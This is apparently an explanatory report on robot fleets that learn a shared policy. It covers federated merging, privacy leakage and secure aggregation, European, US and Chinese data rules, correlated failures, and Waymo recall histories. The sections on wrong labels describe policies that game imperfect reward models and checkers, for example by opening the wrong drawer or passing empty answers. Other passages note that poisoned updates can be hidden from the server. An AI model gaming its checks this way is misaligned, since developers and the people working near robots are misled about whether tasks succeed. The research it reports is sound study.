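FLEET-MERGE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, puts the units in matching order first and averages afterwards:

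w(merged) = (1/N) Σᵢ Pᵢ(wᵢ)

Pᵢ reorders the units in robot i's network. Each unit moves with its connections, so the robot's own policy behaves exactly as before. The policies in the study also had a memory, so the software had to reorder the connections that carry it from one moment to the next in the same way. The average gives every robot equal weight.

To find the right order, the software first averages the networks as they are and uses the result as a reference. Some of the robots then blend their own network with the reference in random proportions and measure how well the blend imitates their local recordings. To improve the blend, they adjust a table of provisional matches, in which a unit can belong, for example, 70% to one position and 30% to another. The software then rounds the table so that each unit has one position, computes a new average and repeats the process. The recordings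 stay on the robots throughout.

The main test used Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Wang and colleagues merged policies repeatedly during training, without pooling the data, and obtained a single policy that performed well on nearly all 50 tasks. They report that their method outperformed other merging methods by more than 50%. Training on pooled data still set the upper limit, and performance declined gradually when the robots merged less often. The networks were small and learned from expert demonstrations in simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how a merged VLA would perform on a factory floor.

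A fleet whose robots all download the same VLA may not need the reordering. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two image-recognition networks worked well if both had started from the same random parameters, but badly otherwise. The reordering would matter more to two companies that had each trained a policy from scratch and wanted to combine them.

### What an update gives away

The recordings stay on the robot, but some of what they show can leave with the update. Consider one layer of a network that multiplies its input x by a set of weights and adds an offset. After a single training example, the gradient, which determines how training changes each parameter, has a simple form for unit i:

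gradient for the weights = gᵢ · x

gradient for the offset = gᵢ

Anyone who receives both can recover x by dividing the first by the second, as long as gᵢ isn't zero. If x is a camera image, the server can recover the image.

Real policies have many layers and train on many images at once. In 2019 Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed that an attacker can still reconstruct images from small batches. The attacker starts with a random image, calculates the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the real one. Reconstruction gets harder when a robot combines more images and takes more training steps before it sends an update, so an update from 600 packing episodes would probably not yield a clear picture of one worker. It might still let an attacker test whether a particular recording was in the training data.

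Secure aggregation, which Keith Bonawitz and colleagues at Google published in 2017, hides the individual updates from the server. Each pair of robots agrees on a secret random number. One robot adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total.

| Robot | Weighted change | Secret numbers | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.06 | +5, +3 | 8.06 |
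| B | −0.06 | −5, +8 | 2.94 |
| C | +0.05 | −3, −8 | −10.95 |
| Total | +0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The real protocol uses arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that the masked numbers reveal nothing. It also has to repair the total when a robot loses its connection halfway through, which takes extra messages and computing time. The total can still reveal one robot's changes. If the owners of robots B and C share their changes with each other, they can subtract them from the total to get A's.

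Random noise protects against that too. The system first limits the overall size of each robot's update to a maximum, C, then adds noise to the total. Differential privacy is the formal guarantee that the outcome would have been almost as likely without any one robot:

P(outcome with the robot) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without it) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection but require more noise, which harms the policy most in small fleets. Suppose a policy has a million parameters, and the noise added to the total has standard deviation C for each of them. After dividing by N robots, the noise has an overall size of about 1,000 · C / N. For 10,000 robots, that is a tenth of the largest update any one of them could send. For four robots, it is 250 times the largest update, which makes the policy useless.

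### Finding the faulty robot

Both protections make a bad update harder to trace. Suppose robot C has a miscalibrated gripper sensor, and its change comes out as +0.50 instead of +0.05. With secure aggregation, the server receives −10.50 from C instead of −10.95, which looks just as random. The total jumps from 0.05 to 0.50, so engineers may well notice a problem, but they can't tell which robot caused it and have no recordings to check. An update poisoned on purpose would be just as hard to trace.

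Three measures can partly remedy this. The server can add up the updates in groups of 50 robots, which narrows the search to one group but also hides each robot among fewer others. Robots can prove cryptographically that an update is below a size limit without revealing the update itself, though a small harmful update would still pass. Each robot could also keep its recordings for a few weeks so that engineers could inspect them, with permission, after an accident, but this means storing more private video in people's homes. If a robot is strong enough to injure someone, there is a good case for letting a few authorised engineers see individual updates, despite some loss of privacy.

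No company appears to have documented a commercial robot fleet that trains its control policy by federated learning. The AgiBot experiments and AWS's package for robot makers both collect recordings centrally. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that federated learning was still unproven in robot control. A company could be using it without saying so, but it would have good reason to advertise it, because privacy helps sell home robots.

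Google has used federated learning for its phone keyboard, which is a much easier case than robots because the models are small, there are millions of phones, and the next word a person types shows whether the prediction was right. The closest case in robotics may be a system for self-driving cars that NVIDIA described in 2024. The recordings still leave the cars, but data centres in different countries train on local recordings and exchange only model updates.

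### European law on recordings and access

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to video or sound that could identify someone. It largely exempts people who record at home for private purposes, but not a company that uses those recordings to train a robot's policy. The company needs a legal ground, such as consent. Consent has to come from the person in the recording, so NEO's owner can't give it for a visiting neighbour.

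The other likely ground is legitimate interests. The company has to show that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that the interests of the people recorded don't outweigh its own. Those people can object. A company would find it easier to justify using blurred video that it deletes after a month than raw footage of a bedroom.

Workers can seldom give valid consent, because they may fear the consequences of refusing their employer. Employers therefore usually need another legal basis for recording them, and often a written risk assessment before they install the robot. They must tell workers what the robot records and why. If a robot records a worker's hand to avoid hitting it, the employer can't simply reuse the video to judge how fast that worker is. German works councils also have a say before an employer introduces equipment that can monitor staff. Remote operators have the same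 rights over recordings of their own work.

Federated learning fits the GDPR's principle of collecting no more data than necessary, but the GDPR still applies to the fleet because its robots film people. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous. Similar reasoning would apply to a model update that reveals someone's image.

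The EU Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives users of connected products a right to the data they generate. The factory that owns or rents the packing robot can ask for its joint angles, error codes and operating times, free of charge, and pass them to an independent repair company. The factory can't use them to develop a competing robot. The maker needs a contract with the factory to use even non-personal data from the robot. New products placed on the market after 12 September 2026 must, where feasible, let users access the data directly.

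The right covers only data the maker has or can easily obtain, so if a robot trains locally and then deletes its recordings, there may be little left to ask for. It doesn't cover the trained policy. The law's preamble also excludes audiovisual content that users record, which could make it harder to claim complete camera footage. The right belongs to the user, so a worker or visitor who wants a copy of their own data has to rely on the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to both laws, including an express rule that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI.

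### American and Chinese limits

The United States has no general federal privacy law that would protect a visitor in a robot's view. State laws vary. California, for instance, requires the consent of everyone in a confidential conversation before anyone records it.

Federal restrictions deal mainly with foreign access. On 28 July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. It based the decision on a national security finding that such robots "collect data that could be leveraged by malign actors to surveil Americans" or could fall under remote control. New models on the list can't be imported or sold without an exemption from the Department of War. China has roughly 85% of the world humanoid market, according to *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China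 over national security* (Chan, 2026).

Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains that the FCC's rule applies regardless of the maker's nationality. A robot counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. The rule covers humanoids, warehouse robots and household robots above 4.4 pounds. The evidence for the rule included a 2026 vulnerability that exposed video and maps from thousands of household robots, which sounds very much like the Romo case. Fixed industrial robots are exempt, and the packing robot would be too if it were fixed to its bench.

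Companies may still import and sell robot models that were already authorised, as Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes. Manufacturers can also keep sending software updates that reduce harm to consumers until at least January 2029. It is less clear whether an update that only teaches a robot a new skill would qualify. Hardware changes need separate permission. The FCC granted the first such permission in October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*, and TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* identifies the robots involved as foreign-made machines in Intel's factories.

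The FCC's rule is a crude way to protect data because it depends on where a robot was built. An older foreign robot can keep recording, and an American one could have the same security hole as the Romo. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 regulates access to the data itself, banning or restricting deals that would give China and five other countries large amounts of Americans' sensitive data, such as precise locations and biometric identifiers. A third rule, from the Commerce Department, covers robotaxis and bars connected-car software with links to China or Russia starting with model year 2027.

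China also restricts data leaving the country. In February 2026 eight government bodies issued vehicle data guidelines covering car makers, parts suppliers and autonomous driving services, according to SESEC's *China Issues Guidelines (2026 Edition) to Regulate Cross-Border Automotive Data Transfers* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *China unveils new auto data transfer rules*, reports that the guidelines list 27 categories and 51 types of "important data" that could face closer oversight. A robotaxi company working in both China and Europe might therefore want to train its models in each place and exchange only model updates. It would still have to convince regulators that nobody could recover important data from those updates.

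From 29 December 2026, exporters will also need licences for certain legged robots and related technology. The official reason is that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Will Require Export Licenses for Certain Legged Robots Dec. 29* (2026) reports that the rules cover a robot with any one of the listed features, such as a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour or the ability to climb 30 centimetres. Two-legged robots are exempt unless they can be assembled into a controlled machine.

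The software controls are broader, covering simulation, data-collection and model-training systems designed for legged robots of any type. Separate controls cover technology for controlling motion and coordinating groups of robots. A Chinese maker may therefore need a licence to give a foreign partner the tools for building digital twins or training a fleet. Some policy updates for robots already abroad could also need a licence. 陈 and colleagues had warned in September that export controls can directly affect remote updates.

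## Why a shared policy makes robots fail together

Every robot in a fleet ends up with the same policy, including any mistakes in it, wherever the fleet's recordings are kept. When several units fail because of one shared fault, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 packing robots, and each has a 0.001 chance of a serious fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, like worn cables or loose screws, about one robot fails a day, and ten or more fail on the same day only about once in 25,000 years.

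Now suppose that every fault comes from the shared policy and affects all the robots at once. Each robot still has a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, and the long-run average is still one failure a day. But all 1,000 robots now fail together on one day in 1,000, on average, and none fail on the other days. A repair crew that can handle ten robots a day would easily keep up with the worn cables, but would need 100 days to repair the whole fleet.

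Real fleets have both kinds of fault. Reliability engineers describe the mixture with the beta factor, the share of a unit's failures that come from a cause common to the whole group:

β = Q(common) / Q(total)

Q(total) is the chance that a particular robot fails on a given day, here 0.001. Q(common) is the chance that a shared cause makes all the robots fail.

| β | Robots failing separately per day | How often the whole fleet fails |
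|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | Practically never |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | One day in 100,000 (about 274 years) |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | One day in 10,000 (about 27 years) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | One day in 2,000 (about 5.5 years) |
| 1 | 0 | One day in 1,000 (about 2.7 years) |

Every row averages one failure a day. The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always affects the whole group. More detailed models give separate probabilities for two, three or more units failing together. Engineers usually estimate β from operating records, which are scarce for software. There seems to be no published value for a learned robot policy.

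A fault in a policy also needs a trigger. All 1,000 robots might misjudge transparent phone cases, but a robot fails only when it encounters one. The robots fail one at a time if transparent cases turn up at random, but they fail together if the customer switches to transparent cases everywhere on the same morning.

### Wrong labels

When software rather than an operator labels the episodes, failed attempts that it mislabels as successes also become training examples, as *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) notes. Such mistakes can be very common. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to build its own success checker and tuned it on 16 episodes of placing objects. The checker then approved 699 later attempts, about 636 of which had failed.

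A checker that looks accurate can also mislead training. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scores camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's exact record of the drawers, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The policies behaved similarly on a physical arm, where training with the reward model raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts.

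The reward model separated successes from failures well overall, because most failures achieved little and scored low. Opening the wrong drawer scored much higher than other failures because it looks like progress. The type of reinforcement learning that Luo and colleagues analyse weights outcomes by exp(score / λ), much as the 16-robot AgiBot system weighted movements. Suppose the right drawer scores 0.7, the wrong drawer 0.6 and all other failures 0.1, with λ = 0.5. After weighting, the right drawer's share of outcomes rises from 17% to 35% and the wrong drawer's from 14% to 23%, while other failures fall from 69% to 42%. A developer who watched only the success rate would see it double, miss the rise in wrong-drawer openings, and might send the new policy to the whole fleet.

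Random labelling mistakes seem to do less harm than repeated ones, at least in language models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a study in which training still worked with up to 40% of the labels reversed, although one model collapsed at 30%. In another study, the model found answers that the checker wrongly accepted, most of them empty, and five of ten training runs collapsed. In a robot fleet, an operator who occasionally presses the wrong button produces random errors. But if the camera angle hides the charger from the checker, the same error recurs in recordings from every bench, and the policy can learn to leave the charger out.

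### Data from a few sites

Suppose 900 of the 1,000 robots pack the same kind of box. Standard imitation learning gives every recorded moment equal weight, as *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) points out, so recordings of the other boxes have little influence on the policy.

In *Beyond the Majority*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how having few demonstrations affects success on ten simulated tasks. When they cut the demonstrations of putting a bowl on a cabinet from 47 to 8, success on that task fell from 52% to zero. Part of the drop came from having less data overall, since success also fell from 79% to 57% on a task that kept all 46 of its demonstrations. Using the rare examples more often in training raised average success only from 26.5% to 27.1% at best, because repeated examples add no variety.

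*Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (2026) reports that policies on simulated and real robots fall back on movements from common tasks when the images contain too little information about a rare one.

Pooling data from separate sites can also teach a policy to ignore its instructions. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, told three simulated policies to put a spoon on a towel. All three had learned from the same pooled dataset, and all three picked up a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different part of that dataset. For two sites with no tasks or camera angles in common, a simple formula gives the strength of the link between angle and task:

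I = 4 / (C + 4)

C is the total variety of tasks and camera angles within the two sites, in bits. If each factory films one task from one angle, C is 0 and I is 1. The policy can then identify the task from the angle alone and do well in training without using the instruction. If each factory films four tasks from four angles, equally often and in every combination, C is 8 and I falls to 0.33. Adding more robots at the same benches wouldn't change C or I.

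### Updates that help on average

An update can raise a policy's average success rate and still make it fail in situations it used to handle. Suppose the old packing policy succeeds in 900 of 1,000 test situations. Retraining fixes 80 of the 100 failures but breaks 30 situations that the old policy handled. The total rises to 950, which doesn't show the 30 new failures, called negative flips. The negative flip rate is their share of the cases that the old version got right, here 30/900, or 3.3%.

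In *Agentic-Teacher*, Teng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to write programs that corrected a simulated robot's failures, then retrained the robot's VLA on the corrected attempts. Average success on ten tasks rose from 79.4% to 87.8%, but success on one task fell from 78% to 56%, and on another from 96% to 88%. With 50 attempts per task, the drop to 88% could easily be chance, but the drop to 56% is less likely to be.

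Some training methods carry more of this risk than others. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which full fine-tuning improved performance on practised tasks but lowered success with unfamiliar objects by 10.6 percentage points. Methods that used a critic to judge possible movements also improved performance on new tasks if the robots had practised enough different tasks.

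Negative flips can be common when language models are updated. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions on a standard programming test. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analysed, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. They also looked for signs, such as low confidence, that an update was likely to break a particular answer, but none was best for every task and update.

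### Forgetting old skills

An update can also erase a whole skill, because learning a new task changes parameters that the old tasks rely on. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained a VLA on five real robot-arm tasks, one after another. Separate policies for each task averaged 86.9 points out of 100. After the fifth task, the single policy averaged 31.4 and scored zero on the second task.

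Mixing old demonstrations into each round of training raised the average to 97.2. Keeping 2% of the old episodes prevented nearly all the forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar benefit in simulation. In one set of tasks, two VLAs lost about 70 to 75 percentage points on earlier tasks without old data, but almost nothing with it. Brief retraining also restored skills that seemed lost, but until then a factory's robots could be unable to do a job such as closing lids.

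This remedy can conflict with privacy. If a company deletes video from people's homes after a month, it has fewer old recordings to mix in. It could keep demonstrations made by its own staff, but these may not cover what the robots learned in homes.

### Learning from its own behaviour

The policy also affects what the fleet records next. If the robots learn to set aside boxes with tangled cables, later recordings will contain few attempts to untangle them, so the policy will hardly improve at this task. *SIME* (2025), a robotics study, warns that training a policy on its own attempts mainly reinforces what it already does and can leave it with only one way of doing a task.

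Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, repeatedly trained simulated robots on their own successful attempts. When every update replaced the previous policy, the success rate fell from 58.5% to 7% in one example. Averaged over three runs on one set of tasks, it fell from 59.3% to 45.5% in six rounds. In a parallel experiment, a new version replaced the old one only if it did at least as well in 200 test attempts, and the success rate fell from 60.2% to 58.0%.

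The loop can be useful. With a better training method, recordings from the latest policy produced results 7 to 9 percentage points higher than recordings from the original policy. But testing each update did not catch every problem. In one run, success during practice fell from 58% to 10% within a few rounds while the test score stayed at 65%.

Language models can collapse in a similar way. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026), a model trained on its own programming attempts improved from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. Training on text from earlier models can also cause model collapse, which *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a gradual loss of the original data's variety.

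Robots have an advantage here because their recordings show what happened, such as whether a box closed, regardless of what the policy predicted. In *π∗0.6* (2025), adding experience from real robots roughly halved a VLA's failure rate on its harder tasks and more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry. A fleet can therefore learn from its own behaviour if the labels are right and someone notices when an update makes the policy worse.

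### The case for sharing

A shared policy also helps engineers find and fix rare faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 robot-hours, a single robot running around the clock would take more than 11 years, on average, to encounter it. A fleet of 1,000 would encounter it after about 100 hours, and one update would repair every robot. If 1,000 customers had each programmed their own robot, each might have to discover and fix the same mistake.

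This is a strong argument for sharing, and it holds even if the policy has many rare faults. Each one that engineers find and fix stops endangering anyone who works near any of the robots. But writing and testing a fix takes time, during which the rest of the fleet remains exposed. The expected number of cases before the fix arrives is

1 + N · T / M

where N is the number of robots, T is the time needed for the fix, and M is the average number of robot-hours between cases. With a ten-day fix, T is 240 hours.

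| Robots | Average time to the first case | Further cases during the fix | Total cases per 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 hours | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 hours | 24 | 2.5 |
| 50,000 | 2 hours | 120 | 2.4 |

The largest fleet is slightly safer for someone who works beside one robot, but the public as a whole sees about 121 cases of the fault instead of three or four. That increase hardly matters if the fault only spoils a cardboard box. If it crushes a hand, the company should probably stop the robots until the fix is ready, though a fleet of 50,000 would lose 12 million robot-hours.

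The calculation also assumes that cases arrive at random and that someone recognises the first one. If all the robots meet the trigger at once, as robotaxi fleets have done, the first case gives no useful warning. The fix also goes to every robot, so it can introduce a new shared fault.

### Running different policies

A company could make it less likely that all 1,000 of its robots stop on the same day by running two policies, each on half of the robots. Suppose each policy has a 0.001 chance per day of a fault that stops its whole half. If the faults are independent, both halves stop on the same day about once in a million days. If a tenth of each policy's faults are common to both policies, both halves stop about one day in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

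Products from different suppliers can still have the same faults. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, notes in its guidance that a different manufacturer does not necessarily mean a different design. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models tend to make similar mistakes. The same problem appears in the three robot policies that picked up the Coke can, since they were different models trained on the same data.

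Training the two policies on separate data would make their faults more independent, but each policy would have less data to learn from. In AgiBot's phone-packing experiment, the policy trained with 32 robots failed 50% more often than the one trained with 64. The company would also have to test and repair two policies.

It could instead train both policies on all the data and choose two that make different mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites evidence that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases. This would avoid losing data but wouldn't protect against wrong labels or missing situations, because both policies would learn from the same recordings.

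Research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm, studies a similar trade-off. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that sharing an algorithm can make a group worse off even if that algorithm is better than any alternative available to its members. Suppose two employers hire from the same applicants using a ranking that underrates a strong candidate, so both miss her. If one employer uses its own, slightly less accurate ranking, it may find her, and the two together may hire better people. Packing robots don't compete in this way, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

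Critics also worry that one algorithm could exclude the same people everywhere. If a shared policy fails to recognise a wheelchair user, that person may have trouble with robots in every shop. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture makes such exclusion more likely, and conclude that monoculture is less harmful than critics have supposed. But they discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, which rarely create the sudden need for help that arises when hundreds of robots stop at once.

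*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that measuring how much two policies fail together depends on what the researcher counts as independent. Suppose 20% of boxes contain tangled cables, and each of two policies fails on half of those and on no others. Each policy fails on 10% of all boxes, so independence would predict that both fail on 1%. If their failures on tangled boxes are unrelated, both actually fail on 5%. A researcher who allows for the difficulty of tangled cables would find no excess agreement, but the factory still has five times as many boxes that neither policy can pack as the 1% prediction implies.

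Giving robots different policies is most useful where losing many robots at once would be much worse than losing the same number over several months, as in a hospital that relies on robots to deliver medicines. At a packing bench, a separate safeguard may be cheaper, such as a light barrier that stops the arm when a hand crosses it. The barrier doesn't use the learned policy, so a bad update to the policy won't disable it. But it protects only a fixed area, so a home robot that moves from room to room would need something more flexible.

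## What robotaxi recalls and stoppages show about shared faults

The fullest public record of faults shared by a whole fleet comes from robotaxis. When Waymo decides that its driving system has a safety defect, it files a recall report with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it. Waymo owns all the cars and usually fixes the fault by sending them new software or changing where they may drive, so they seldom have to be brought in for repair.

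In one early case, two Waymo cars made the same mistake within minutes of each other. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software could wrongly predict the path of a vehicle in this position. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Human drivers might also have misjudged the pickup, but the second Waymo car had the same fault as the first, and a fix could not have reached it in a few minutes.

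The table lists eight recalls that Waymo filed from February 2024 to November 2026. Details of the two November recalls come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Details of the other six come from NHTSA's published documents.

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
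|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2024 | Wrongly predicted the path of a vehicle towed at an angle | 444 | New software, 20 December 2023 to 12 January 2024 |
| 10 June 2024 | Could hit a pole standing in the roadway | 672 | New software and maps, on all cars by 6 June 2024 |
| 12 May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | 1,212 | New software, 7 November to 26 December 2024 |
| 10 December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus still had its lights flashing or stop arm out | 3,067 | New software, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
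| 6 May 2026 | Slowed but did not always stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, 20 April 2026; no final remedy at the time of filing |
| 12 June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | 3,871 | New software, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| 19 November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | 4,488 | No freeway driving for now; no final remedy yet |
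| 19 November 2026 | Responded wrongly to people directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | New software, on all cars by 6 November 2026 |

In the six filings up to June 2026, Waymo put the "estimated percentage with defect" at 100%. It counts the cars that can drive without a person and have the affected software version, and all of them have the fault because they run the same code. The share can be much lower for a mechanical part. If a factory made bad bolts for a week, a carmaker might recall every car from that month and estimate that 5% of them have a bad bolt.

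On the worst day in the filings, seven of 3,871 cars drove into construction zones, or about one in 550. The others had the same weakness but did not encounter the same conditions that day.

Hardware recalls of the same cars are different. In March 2026 the carmaker JLR sent its repairers *High Voltage (HV) Battery Pack Assembly Thermal Overload* (2026), a notice about the battery packs in Waymo's 2021 Jaguar I-PACE cars. JLR warned anyone else reading it not to assume that any particular car had the problem.

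The number of vehicles in each recall mostly follows the size of the fleet. The November recalls covered ten times as many cars as the first one because Waymo had ten times as many cars, so the increase doesn't show whether the software got worse. The column adds up to 22,033 vehicles, almost five times the fleet, because Waymo recalled many of the same cars repeatedly.

### How long the repairs took

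A company that controls every car in a fleet can respond quickly to a single event. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo restricted the whole fleet that same day. It used weather-related limits and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where they might flood, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software still had the fault, though, and on 11 May NHTSA noted that the final remedy was in development.

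Changing the software takes longer. After a car hit a utility pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024, it took Waymo 16 days to get new software and a new map onto every car. The fault needed four conditions at once, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024):

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the driving surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score", presumably an estimate of how serious a collision would be.
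- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else stood near the pole that the car would have avoided.

The map was part of the fault here. Cars that share a map share its omissions, even if their driving software is perfect.

Waymo's robotaxis hit gates and chains 16 times between December 2022 and 11 December 2024, injuring no one. NHTSA asked Waymo about seven of these collisions in May 2024, and Waymo later reported the other nine. The last happened while Waymo was still rolling out improved software. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo wrote that it had identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA began its inquiry, and that the new version "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting them. The collisions didn't happen in a cluster, probably because each car encounters such barriers separately.

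Waymo filed that recall more than four months after the last car received the new software. All four recalls from 2024 and 2025 came after the repair. In 2026, three of the four recalls came before Waymo had a final remedy, so it seems that either the recent faults were harder to fix or Waymo has been quicker to file.

### An update that sent cars past school buses

An update introduced the fault behind the school-bus recall. American drivers must normally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software also had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The update made these two requirements conflict by changing how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

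That change was in a release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then clear the road by driving past while children were still getting on or off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus before its stop arm had retracted.

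The old version had handled these buses correctly in this respect, so the case resembles the negative flips that researchers measure when they retrain a model. The fault would have been hard to find by testing the prediction software alone, because the new predictions may well have been better on average and the feature for priority vehicles had not changed.

In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, and traced the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction outside its normal schedule. All affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

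A lawyer for the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA that Waymo cars had illegally passed the district's school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, The Robot Report writes. In one case, the lawyer said, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Five of these cases came after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) dates those five to November. Some of those cars might not have had the update yet, since the rollout took 12 days. Waymo said its cars now did better around school buses than human drivers.

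But the incidents were still happening in January 2026, about two months after every affected car had received the correction. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January, along with similar ones.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the correction had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. NHTSA found that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025.

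This is good evidence that the update did not end the problem, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. The period before the correction lasted about two months, and the period after it almost a year. If cars had passed ten buses a month for two months and then three a month for nine months of school, 27 of the 47 incidents would have come after the correction, even though the monthly number had dropped by 70%. NHTSA would need to know how often Waymo cars meet stopped school buses to work out the rate at which they pass them. It would also need to know whether the same error caused the later incidents.

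### Construction zones, twice

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. On 11 April 2026 one of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to respond better to closures. These included better information about where roads would close, but the software fault remained.

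On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones and into freeway lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, a car might have swerved into the closed lane to avoid a hazard in its own. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June.

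The new software made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave these zones higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles there. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in May, a Waymo carrying a couple in San Francisco sped through a construction zone with police behind it. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June every affected car had the new software.

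Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars drove into closed lanes eight more times. Waymo sent out another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closures. Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to overtake California Highway Patrol vehicles on Highway 280 during a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that even a driver who had never seen a traffic break would probably stay behind the police.

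California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". To return, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It can continue testing there with a trained specialist in the car. Waymo, which had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, then stopped it nationwide (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed the recall of 4,488 vehicles, and it is still working on a final remedy.

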